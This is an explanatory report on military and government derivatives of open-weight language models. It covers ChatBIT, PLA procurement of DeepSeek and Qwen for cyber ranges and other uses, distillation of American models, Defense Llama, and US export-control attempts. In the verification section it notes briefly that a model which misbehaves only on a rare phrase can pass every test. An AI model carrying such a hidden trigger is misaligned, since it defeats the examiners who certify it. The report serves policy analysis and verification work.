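# Military and State-Built Derivatives of Open-Weight AI Models

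## Released weights, their derivatives and what a check can cover

The Japan Times (2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work, on Meta's Llama model. They described it in a June 2024 paper and came from three institutions, two of which are under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. Llama was publicly available, so they needed no help from Meta.

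An army that builds a model in this way keeps the result secret on its own machines, but any government, company or university can download the same Llama model the army started from and test it for as long as it likes. Outsiders might therefore test the public model to draw conclusions about the military one, or attach legal duties to the public model in the hope that they will also apply to the military one. Whether either approach can work depends partly on what passes from the public model to the military one.

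### Weights and open weights

A language model consists of a fairly short piece of code, which lays out a series of calculations, and a very large set of numbers used in them, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better, over and over across an enormous body of writing. Two models with the same code can behave quite differently because their weights differ. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the code, which is usually public, has the model.

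A small model has a few billion weights. One with 7 billion takes up about 15 gigabytes (Bin Adil and Aamir, *modelDNA*, 2026) and will run on a good laptop. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a much larger model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights (Guangming Online, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026).

Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers. A customer sends text and gets text back, and the company can log the exchange, refuse it or close the account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually under a licence. Users can then run the model on their own hardware, even on a network with no outside connection, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or take back the downloaded files.

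Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source in the older sense, which would include what someone needs to rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full recipe for its training data. An outsider can read every weight in such a model and still not know what data it was trained on.

### Ways of making a derivative

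A derivative is a model that someone makes by changing the weights of an existing one. The released model they start from is the base model, whether or not its developer has already tuned it for chat. (Engineers often keep "base" for the untuned version, so the word needs some care.)

The simplest method is full fine-tuning, which trains the whole model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. For ChatBIT, that set held about 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, though most change only a little. It costs far less than training from scratch, but the computer must keep several extra numbers in memory for each weight during training, so a large model needs a lot of expensive hardware.

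Low-rank adapters get round most of that cost. The bulk of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Take one such matrix W, with d rows and k columns. Instead of adjusting W itself, the engineer freezes it and trains two thin matrices alongside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number such as 8. The matrix in use is then

W' = W + BA

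The product BA has the same shape as W, so adding it can change any entry of W, but only in combinations of r basic patterns. The method assumes that the change a new task needs is simple even if the model is complex, and for many tasks this holds. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Only these numbers need the extra memory during training and have to go into the file that the engineer passes on, which may be some tens of megabytes, compared with 15 gigabytes for the base. The user can then either load the adapter alongside the unchanged base or add BA to W once and save a complete new model.

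Merging needs no training at all. It combines several models by arithmetic on their weights, and the models are usually fine-tunes of one common base. In one common version, with W again for the base and W₁, W₂ and so on for the fine-tunes, the merged weights are

W' = W + λ₁(W₁ − W) + λ₂(W₂ − W) + …

Each bracketed term is the change one round of fine-tuning made to the weights, and each λ sets how much of that change to keep. Someone with one model tuned for Korean and another tuned for programming can try to combine the two skills in an afternoon. The merged model has more than one parent, so its lineage has more than one branch.

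Compression makes a model fit on smaller devices, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits. Bin Adil and Aamir worked with a compressed copy of Mistral-7B, a French model, that takes up 4.4 gigabytes. It uses a little under five bits per weight, compared with sixteen in the original. The copy behaves much like the original, although rounding has changed nearly every weight.

People use these methods in sequence. A model on a vehicle's onboard computer might be a compressed copy of a merge of two fine-tunes. Its lineage is the chain of models leading back to the base.

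Distillation falls outside that chain because it copies no weights. An engineer instead trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model picks up some of the old one's behaviour, possibly including its faults, but may have a different size and design. Distillation also works on closed models, since it needs only their outputs. Bin Adil and Aamir, whose software compares weights to look for related models, exclude distillation because it leaves no similarity in the weights for their method to find. A legal duty based on descent by weights would not cover a distilled model either, however closely it imitated the original.

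### The scale of open-weight use

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes the American company Hugging Face's hub as the main global platform for sharing open weights since 2019. The hub passed 2 million public models in 2025, by the company's own count (Hugging Face, 2026). The company's autumn 2026 report, released on 30 November, put the number above 3 million, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

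According to Hugging Face, Chinese models accounted for 41% of all downloads in the year to March 2026, more than any other country's. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excluded the many small special-purpose models and tracked about 1,500 leading language models. Chinese models had 1.15 billion (56%) of that group's 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, and American models had 723 million.

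The shift has gone further among derivatives. Lambert and Brand traced 70% of the new derivatives that appeared in February 2026 to a Chinese base, up from 10% in November 2023. Nearly all of these descend from Qwen, Alibaba's model family. People added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives to the hub every day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face figures that Constellation Research quotes, and by November the total had passed 170,000. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were also adaptations of Chinese models, according to Hugging Face's account in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻.

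All these counts are rough. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives in August, about twice what Hugging Face counted that month. Part of the gap may come from how derivatives are counted. Hugging Face's own figure in March was 113,000, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Download counts are just as rough, because automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a large organisation may download a model once and run it for years.

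A worse problem for military models is that the statistics count only derivatives whose makers published them and named the base model. The hub's field for naming a base model is optional and nobody checks it. Over 60% of models on the hub name no parent, according to research that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Lambert and Brand's shares rely on the same field, so they have the same limitation. If an army fine-tunes a model on a closed network, the statistics would include perhaps one download and no derivative.

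The concentration of downloads favours checking base models. By Hugging Face's count, the 200 most downloaded models account for almost half of all downloads. An institute could examine the base models that matter, but not hundreds of thousands of derivatives, even leaving aside those that nobody uploads.

### What verifying a released model involves

Verification means checking a claim about a model without relying on its owner's word. With a released model, the examiner has to identify which file they are examining and then measure what it does.

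Examiners identify the file with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one bit anywhere in the file unpredictably flips about half the bits of the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If an examiner publishes the hash with the results, anyone with a copy of the model can compute its hash and check whether it is the model that was examined.

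An examiner with black-box access can test a model only by sending inputs and looking at the outputs. Such tests can check whether the model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, whether it favours one country's account of a border dispute, or how often it gets a map reference wrong. An examiner with white-box access can also read the model's weights and observe its internal calculations as it runs. Open weights allow both kinds of access without anyone's permission.

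However, tests cover only a sample of the practically endless possible inputs. An examiner may try tens of thousands, and a model that misbehaves only on a rare phrase can still pass them all. So a certificate for a base model, read strictly, is essentially a record that the file with a particular hash gave particular results on particular tests.

Changing a single weight from, say, 0.0213 to 0.0214 gives the file a different hash, so the certificate no longer covers it, even though hardly any user would notice a difference in the outputs. Full fine-tuning changes billions of weights, and merging and compression also produce new files. Comparing two hashes doesn't show how different the models are. A copy with one altered weight, a heavily retrained descendant and a model from an unrelated company all fail to match in the same way. Showing that two different files are related requires a lineage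 test, which is a statistical comparison of their weights.

If the user keeps an adapter in a separate file, the base file does not change and its hash still matches the certificate. But the base and adapter together may behave in ways that the examiner of the base never saw. An inspector who saw only the matching hash would know that the certified file is on the machine, but would still need to know what else the operator loads with it.

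A certificate for the base model therefore does not cover its derivatives, however thoroughly the base is tested. The direct remedy is to hash and test each derivative, which requires access that a military owner has strong reasons to refuse.

### Evidence, law and the parties

A certificate tied to the hash of a base model does not cover a fine-tuned derivative, because the derivative has a different hash. What examiners found in the base is still some evidence about the derivative, though. A fine-tuned Llama keeps most of the original Llama, so a weakness in the original may well appear in it. Fine-tuning may also have removed the weakness or added abilities that the base lacked.

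The other question is whether the holders of a derivative could have a legal duty because of the base model it came from. Such a duty, called a lineage obligation, might require a state to declare which base it used, for example, or to pass on a warning about a known fault.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Even if researchers proved that a certain flaw in a base model survives every kind of fine-tuning, an army could keep using its derivative unless a rule forbade it. A treaty could also require states to declare their base models even if researchers could learn very little about derivatives from testing the base models. Both questions require knowing that one model does descend from the other.

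The base developer, such as Meta or Alibaba, knows the most about how it trained the model, and it writes the licence. Licences can include an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the policy for Llama 3 ruled out military applications, but that enforcement is a challenge. The developer's government can make rules for the developer before release, but it can't make rules for a foreign ministry of defence that uses the model afterwards.

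Only the state that builds a derivative has the new weights, and it decides who else can see them. Everyone else, allies and rivals alike, can study the base model, but they have to ask a partner to learn whether its planning software has inherited a fault from that model. The countries supplying the base and building the derivative vary from case to case. Chinese developers built ChatBIT on an American model, while, according to Guangming Online, Singapore's government-backed AI programme chose the Chinese model Qwen for its latest regional model.

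## What militaries and governments have built on released models

### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is the best-documented military derivative because its makers, Zhang, Li and colleagues, described it in a Chinese defence journal, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024). They wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news reports and websites. They thought existing models invented too many facts for this work. Three of the six authors were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one was at Minzu University of China. The other two were at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, one for military information research and one for defence technology. The only funding they list is a grant from Beijing's natural science foundation.

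The ChatBIT team fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. Because the records came from the internet, they probably contained no military secrets. The team may have trained only a low-rank adapter. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes that method and cites the ChatBIT paper.

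Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT's answers to questions on military knowledge with those of Vicuna-13B, a general chat model that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama. They used four measures of how much wording each answer shared with a reference answer. BLEU is based on the share of short word sequences in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for answers that are too short. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. ChatBIT scored higher by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

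These leads are small, and an answer can score well by matching the reference's wording even if its facts are wrong. Suppose the reference answer is "The brigade has crossed the river" and a model answers "The brigade has not crossed the river". The answer contains all six words of the reference and four of its five word pairs, so it scores well, but it would badly mislead a commander who relied on it. Fine-tuning on military dialogues also teaches a model the vocabulary of military answers, which alone might explain a lead of two or three points.

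Cheung recounts two examples from the paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave the fuller explanation of a Chinese measure for evaluating weapons. The researchers chose these examples themselves, and two answers are too few to show how often ChatBIT makes mistakes.

The Reuters report that made ChatBIT widely known, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), made it sound stronger by saying it had beaten models roughly 90% as capable as "ChatGPT-4". That figure seems to come from Vicuna's developers, who claimed in March 2023 that their model had about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, using GPT-4 to score the answers. Their test covered general conversation, which has little to do with military intelligence.

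Nobody has shown that the PLA uses ChatBIT. According to Pomfret and Pang, the researchers did not say whether it was in service, and described strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore later. Reuters could not confirm what the model can do. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records used to fine-tune it "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) most models are trained on. She had reason to ask what the team had gained, though her comparison is a little unfair because a fine-tuning set is always far smaller than the text used to train the base model.

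Published accounts also disagree about the base model, which is much more likely to be the first LLaMA than Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B in their abstract, and Mobile World Live's *Chinese researchers employ Meta AI Llama model*, a summary of the Reuters report, also gives Llama 13B. But Pomfret and Pang give "Llama 2 13B" with a release date of February 2023, and the copy in The Japan Times gives "an earlier Llama 2 13B". Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, so the date matches the first LLaMA. Cheung links the base model to Llama 2 but cites Meta's paper on the first LLaMA and gives that model's training corpus of one trillion tokens.

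The difference matters for verification because Meta trained the two models separately and they share no weights. Someone who tested Llama 2 to learn about ChatBIT would probably be testing the wrong model, even though ChatBIT's makers had published the name of the right one.

Other Chinese institutions worked with Llama at about the same time. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in a simulation of radar jamming in air combat. The language model set the overall jamming parameters, and a second system that learned by trial and error made moment-to-moment adjustments. According to Cheung, the combination raised the score for jamming strategies by about 25 to 31 percent. That score depends on how closely the simulated radar resembles a real one. Engineers at an institute of the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to direct the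 computer-controlled forces in training simulations. A third group wrote about using Llama for police work, which Cheung says was under study in the city of Yueqing.

### Chinese models in the PLA's purchasing records

The PLA has since turned largely to Chinese models. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the American security company Recorded Future, concluded that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on both foreign and Chinese models. The foreign models came from Meta, OpenAI and the research project BigScience, among others, and the Chinese ones from developers including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tsinghua University. A Chinese defence contractor claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence. Recorded Future took this as a sign that the PLA was likely using DeepSeek for intelligence, but warned that companies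 selling such tools have reason to exaggerate.

Much of the other evidence comes from PLA procurement notices. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified dozens of notices over six months that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the total, since the PLA's purchasing platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private firms had won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a company whose machines run mainly on Huawei chips. Reuters found about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated bodies that named DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

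The notices in the table come from two later reviews. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from three years and is the source of the 2025 notices. The others come from a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November 2026. The investigation included PLA purchasing records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes.

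| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network, open to local adaptation | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber range, where staff practise attacking and defending computer systems | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
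| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Drafting and checking medical records, help with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
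| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek |

McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and for a DeepSeek model to work with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

The notices show that units across the PLA want these models and are willing to pay for them, but they are less reliable as a count of projects. The two cyber-range notices, issued sixteen months apart, both list "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements. Two units may have copied the same standard wording, or one project may have gone out to tender twice. The notices also record only what buyers asked for. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

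Most of these notices also leave unclear whether the PLA intends to make a derivative at all. The October 2024 notice provided for local adaptation of GLM, which could well mean fine-tuning. But a hospital that wants DeepSeek to draft medical records might install the published file unchanged. In that case, test results for the public model would apply to the hospital's copy until someone loaded an adapter or changed the instructions given to it.

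A model with a Chinese name can also have a foreign base. "DeepSeek-70B", the name in the May 2025 notice, does not exactly match any DeepSeek release. The closest match is a model that DeepSeek published in January 2025 after fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, on outputs from its own larger R1 model. If the laboratory meant that model, it was asking for a descendant of Llama, and a fault in Meta's weights might have reached the laboratory through DeepSeek's version.

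Some evidence goes beyond tenders. Cheung and Lau report that pilot tests of some systems are under way. They also cite a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters and said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. He did not describe any use on board an aircraft.

PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some praise its low demand for computing power, which would suit drones and other platforms whose connections an enemy can jam. Others report unstable tactical outputs, such as overly aggressive target assignment, and tests on samples too small to support firm conclusions. Their technical claims also need checking. Cheung and Lau report that experts at a PLA artillery academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and prefer the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek made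 R1 by training the V3 base further, and both have 671 billion weights. The experts, or someone reporting their views, may have confused the two models or meant one of DeepSeek's smaller releases.

Chinese developers may also be closer to the PLA than Meta was. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. A developer that helped an army adapt its model would know things about the derivative that nobody could learn from the published weights.

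### Training on the outputs of American models

Chinese military researchers have also drawn on American models whose weights they could not download. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that people linked to the PLA widely use distillation (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). Jamestown's Sunny Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters verified the literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases.

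Reuters reported that researchers at PLA Unit 96941 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, which would mean they sent the code to an American company. They then trained a Chinese model on GPT-3.5's summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks.

The unit's own abstract supports a less alarming interpretation. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that many organisations cannot send their code to an outside company. As an alternative, it describes training an open-source model with 350 million weights on sample outputs from GPT-3.5, so that it could write one-sentence descriptions of code about as well as GPT-3.5 does. The abstract follows, almost sentence by sentence, that of *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), from the University of Notre Dame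 in Indiana.

Su and McMillan had asked GPT-3.5 to describe 2.15 million pieces of publicly available Java code in one sentence each. In a test, 15 programmers preferred GPT-3.5's descriptions to those written by human programmers in 80% of comparisons. Su and McMillan then trained small models on the descriptions, including one with 350 million weights that fits on a single graphics card, and released everything. With those files, the PLA researchers could have repeated the experiment without contacting OpenAI or showing it any military code. The Chinese paper's abstract fits a replication of an American university's work at least as well as it fits a leak of military code, though the full paper may describe more.

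The unit's identity is uncertain. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which runs China's missiles, because its number begins with 96, the prefix the PLA gives to Rocket Force units.

Other papers in the review describe distilling different models for different purposes. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier meant for social media monitoring. A team from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police had an OpenAI model write eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and trained a model on the results. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence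 Technology used distillation, a standard engineering method, to shrink an image model so that a drone could analyse live video with its communications cut. Their published account does not mention an American model. The total of 80 therefore indicates how common distillation is in Chinese military research, but it is not a count of American models copied for military use.

The Chinese base models may also derive partly from American models, through distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers had trained on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Moonshot has denied a similar allegation about Kimi K3. Cheung cites an experiment led by researchers at the Chinese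 Academy of Sciences, who got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. These answers are weak evidence of distillation by themselves, because a model can also learn them from the many chatbot self-descriptions on the web.

If the agencies are right, a PLA tool built on Qwen may have learned some of its behaviour from an American model, even though its lineage would trace back only to Alibaba. Anthropic told Reuters that models distilled from others may lose the safeguards of the originals.

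### Defense Llama

In November 2024, Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data, announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for the American military. Scale AI had fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Defense Department policy, and offered it only inside controlled government systems. Meta announced at the same time that US agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work, an exception to its general ban on military use.

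In this case the maker publicly named the base model, the base developer approved, and the customer was publicly known. Outsiders still could not get the derivative's weights, but Scale's publicity included a sample exchange about which guided bombs to use against a concrete building. The Intercept showed it to weapons experts later that month, and they considered the advice worthless. The example shows that a company can fine-tune a model on military doctrine and the law of war and still advertise it with a poor answer. It does not show that the model usually answers this badly, or that anyone has planned a strike with it.

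### National language models on foreign bases

Civilian governments adapt foreign models mostly because the big developers serve their languages badly and training a large model from scratch costs too much. In December 2024 an institute at Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan released KazLLM, a Kazakh-language model it built on Meta's Llama 3.1 with government backing. Poland's digital affairs ministry followed in February 2025 with PLLuM, a family of Polish models. Some are built on Llama 3.1 and others on models from the French company Mistral. The ministry planned to use PLLuM for an assistant in the app Poles use to carry and show their official documents.

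In December 2025, Ukraine's digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar chose Google's Gemma as the base for a national model. Singapore's regional model has moved from Llama to Gemma and then to Qwen. Versions with the same product name therefore descend from three unrelated models, so a fault found in Llama would be a reason to examine the Llama-based version but not the others.

These civilian projects are much easier to check than anything in the PLA's records. The Kazakh and Polish teams named their base models and published the weights of their own, so anyone can compare each model with its base or run the same test on both. This openness can be awkward for a government that wants to call its model homegrown, as South Korea found in a public dispute over whether entrants in its national programme had reused foreign weights. A government can also fine-tune a published national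 model again for its police or army, in which case the public record would cover the published model but not the version in use.

### Gaps in the public record

Almost everything known about military derivatives comes from people who wanted to publish, sell or buy something. Researchers report the tests that went well, and contractors advertise their products. Cheung estimates that Chinese academic and military journals take one to two years to publish work, so papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe experiments on the American models of 2023 and 2024. The PLA may have much better systems by now, and may have quietly dropped many of those described in the papers.

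China also takes up so much of the record partly because people have looked there more. Jamestown, the Georgetown researchers and the House committees, all based in Washington, search Chinese journals and purchasing records. Similar scrutiny of other militaries would probably turn up more cases. Searches of open records also cannot find secret purchases in any country, and those are likely to include the most sensitive uses.

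For the systems that do appear, an outsider can at best learn the base model's name from a paper or tender. That name may be too vague to identify the file the engineers started from, and even when it is exact, later accounts can get it wrong, as they did with ChatBIT. The chairmen of the two House committees described the same difficulty in the United States. In the foreword to their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, they wrote that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products, and that tracing such derivatives is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. They had company documents, written answers and classified briefings, while someone studying the PLA's command system has a procurement notice for servers that can run Qwen and DeepSeek. From that notice, a reader can't tell which of Alibaba's many Qwen releases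 the unit installed, or whether its engineers changed the weights.

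## The view that nothing can follow released weights

Once an army has downloaded a model, the developer can't get it back. Two groups draw opposite conclusions from this. One wants governments to decide before release which models are too dangerous to publish, because they can't withdraw a model afterwards. The other thinks developers may as well publish, because an army that can't have one model will use another. Neither group expects a legal duty attached to the weights to bind a foreign ministry of defence.

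### Why nobody can undo a release

Meta tried to limit who could get the first LLaMA, which is probably the model ChatBIT's makers used. In February 2023 it gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week, someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Some websites took down their copies when Meta complained, but nobody could remove the copies on private computers.

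Copying a model costs almost nothing. LLaMA-13B takes up about 26 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit connection can transfer in roughly 35 minutes, and every copy works as well as the original.

A developer can do little to enforce a licence against an army. To win a case against the Academy of Military Science, Meta would have to persuade a Chinese court to rule against the Chinese army, or sue in an American court, where foreign states have wide immunity. Even if it won, the academy would still have the model files.

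In the House Homeland Security Committee's report, the two chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" that equipment, but no such programme could reach every private copy of a model.

An army can keep a released model indefinitely, but the model becomes less useful as newer ones appear. A model from 2023 is weak by the standards of 2026, and the developer can withhold the next version. A large model also needs chips that an army may struggle to buy. The inability to recall a copy matters most when the model has an ability that stays dangerous for years, such as knowledge of how to make a nerve agent. It matters much less for translation or document drafting, where a better model will probably replace it within a year.

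### The "published" exclusion

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls US exports of civilian technology with military uses through the Export Administration Regulations. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology falls outside these regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough.

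Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted buyers. An American company that sent Zhipu the weights of a closed model would normally need a licence. If the company posted them publicly on Hugging Face instead, it would not need a licence, and Zhipu could download them.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether models with restrictive licences count as published. Meta lets people redistribute Llama only under certain conditions and forbids some uses. The provision does not specify how many conditions a developer can attach before a freely downloadable file stops counting as published.

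BIS has narrowed the exclusion before. Some published encryption software is still controlled, as are certain files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make firearms. The exception for firearm files, added in 2020, is a fairly close precedent because it also covers files on the internet that anyone can turn into something dangerous. BIS or Congress could write a similar exception for weights, but it would not affect models that are already public.

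The US Constitution might limit such an exception. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that courts treat computer code as protected speech and that a ban on publishing it would have to pass the strictest test. The claim about the test is too strong. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that code is speech but applied a less demanding test and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Weights are also further from ordinary speech than code is, because a training algorithm sets them and no person writes or reads them.

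### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the export of some model weights. Its preamble cited an American intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications. It also gave cyber attacks, mass surveillance and help for amateurs trying to make weapons of mass destruction as reasons for control. According to the law firm Steptoe, in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

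The rule covered closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a measure BIS chose as a stand-in for ability. Another law firm, Perkins Coie, explains that exporting the weights of such a model to any country would have required a licence, although the rule made exceptions for some allied countries.

BIS left open-weight models out of its export controls, partly because of the "published" exclusion and partly as a policy judgement. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the agency's view that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", which left room for BIS to decide differently later.

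ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model. If someone published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. BIS evidently saw little point in restricting exports of a closed model when a foreign buyer could download something comparable.

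Most military derivatives are closed models built from open ones, and such models had their own threshold for control. Perkins Coie reports that control applied if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total. The higher figure counted, according to a law firm's summary quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*.

ChatBIT would have fallen far below both limits. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion weights and one trillion tokens, that gives 7.8 × 10²², about 1/1,300 of the main threshold. If the 100,000 dialogues used to fine-tune ChatBIT averaged 500 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than one six-millionth of the limit for extra training. That limit was higher than the total operations used to train China's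 largest models at the time. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the most for any Chinese model in its comparison for 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was stricter about descendants of closed models. If a foreign company produced weights above the threshold in a data centre with controlled American chips, the weights came under American rules, even if someone had since fine-tuned or compressed them. So BIS was willing, at least on paper, to keep controlling a model through later changes, but it did not try this with published models.

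The rule's security guidelines for overseas data centres show the same contrast. Operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. Any connection fast enough to extract the whole model within six months needed extra protection. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is only about 63 kilobytes per second. Yet the guidelines end with an exemption for "intentional publication", so the model's owner could still publish the same weights to the whole world.

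BIS could reasonably expect owners not to release weights often, since few companies give away a model that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. But an army gets the same file whether such releases are rare or common.

The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Steptoe reports that the administration thought the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

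### Other American attempts at control

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than BIS. The ENFORCE Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in May 2024, would have given the Commerce Department clearer power to control exports of AI systems. Its supporters worried partly about open models, which were hard to control under existing law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but Congress did not pass it. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on exporting AI technology to China or importing it from there, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Because people in China can download from American websites, the ban could have covered any public release of weights.

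California's legislature took another approach in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care before release to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from copies that other people had modified. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The government's strongest action so far concerned closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's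 *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The order may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt to a model never receives its weights, so it is doubtful that anything has been exported. The essay also notes that the Commerce Department had no existing control category for weights, because the one in the Diffusion Rule had been dropped with the rest of the rule. The order still showed how quickly a government can restrict a closed model. If Anthropic had already published Fable's weights, the same letter might have stopped it from distributing more copies, but anyone who already had a copy could have kept using it.

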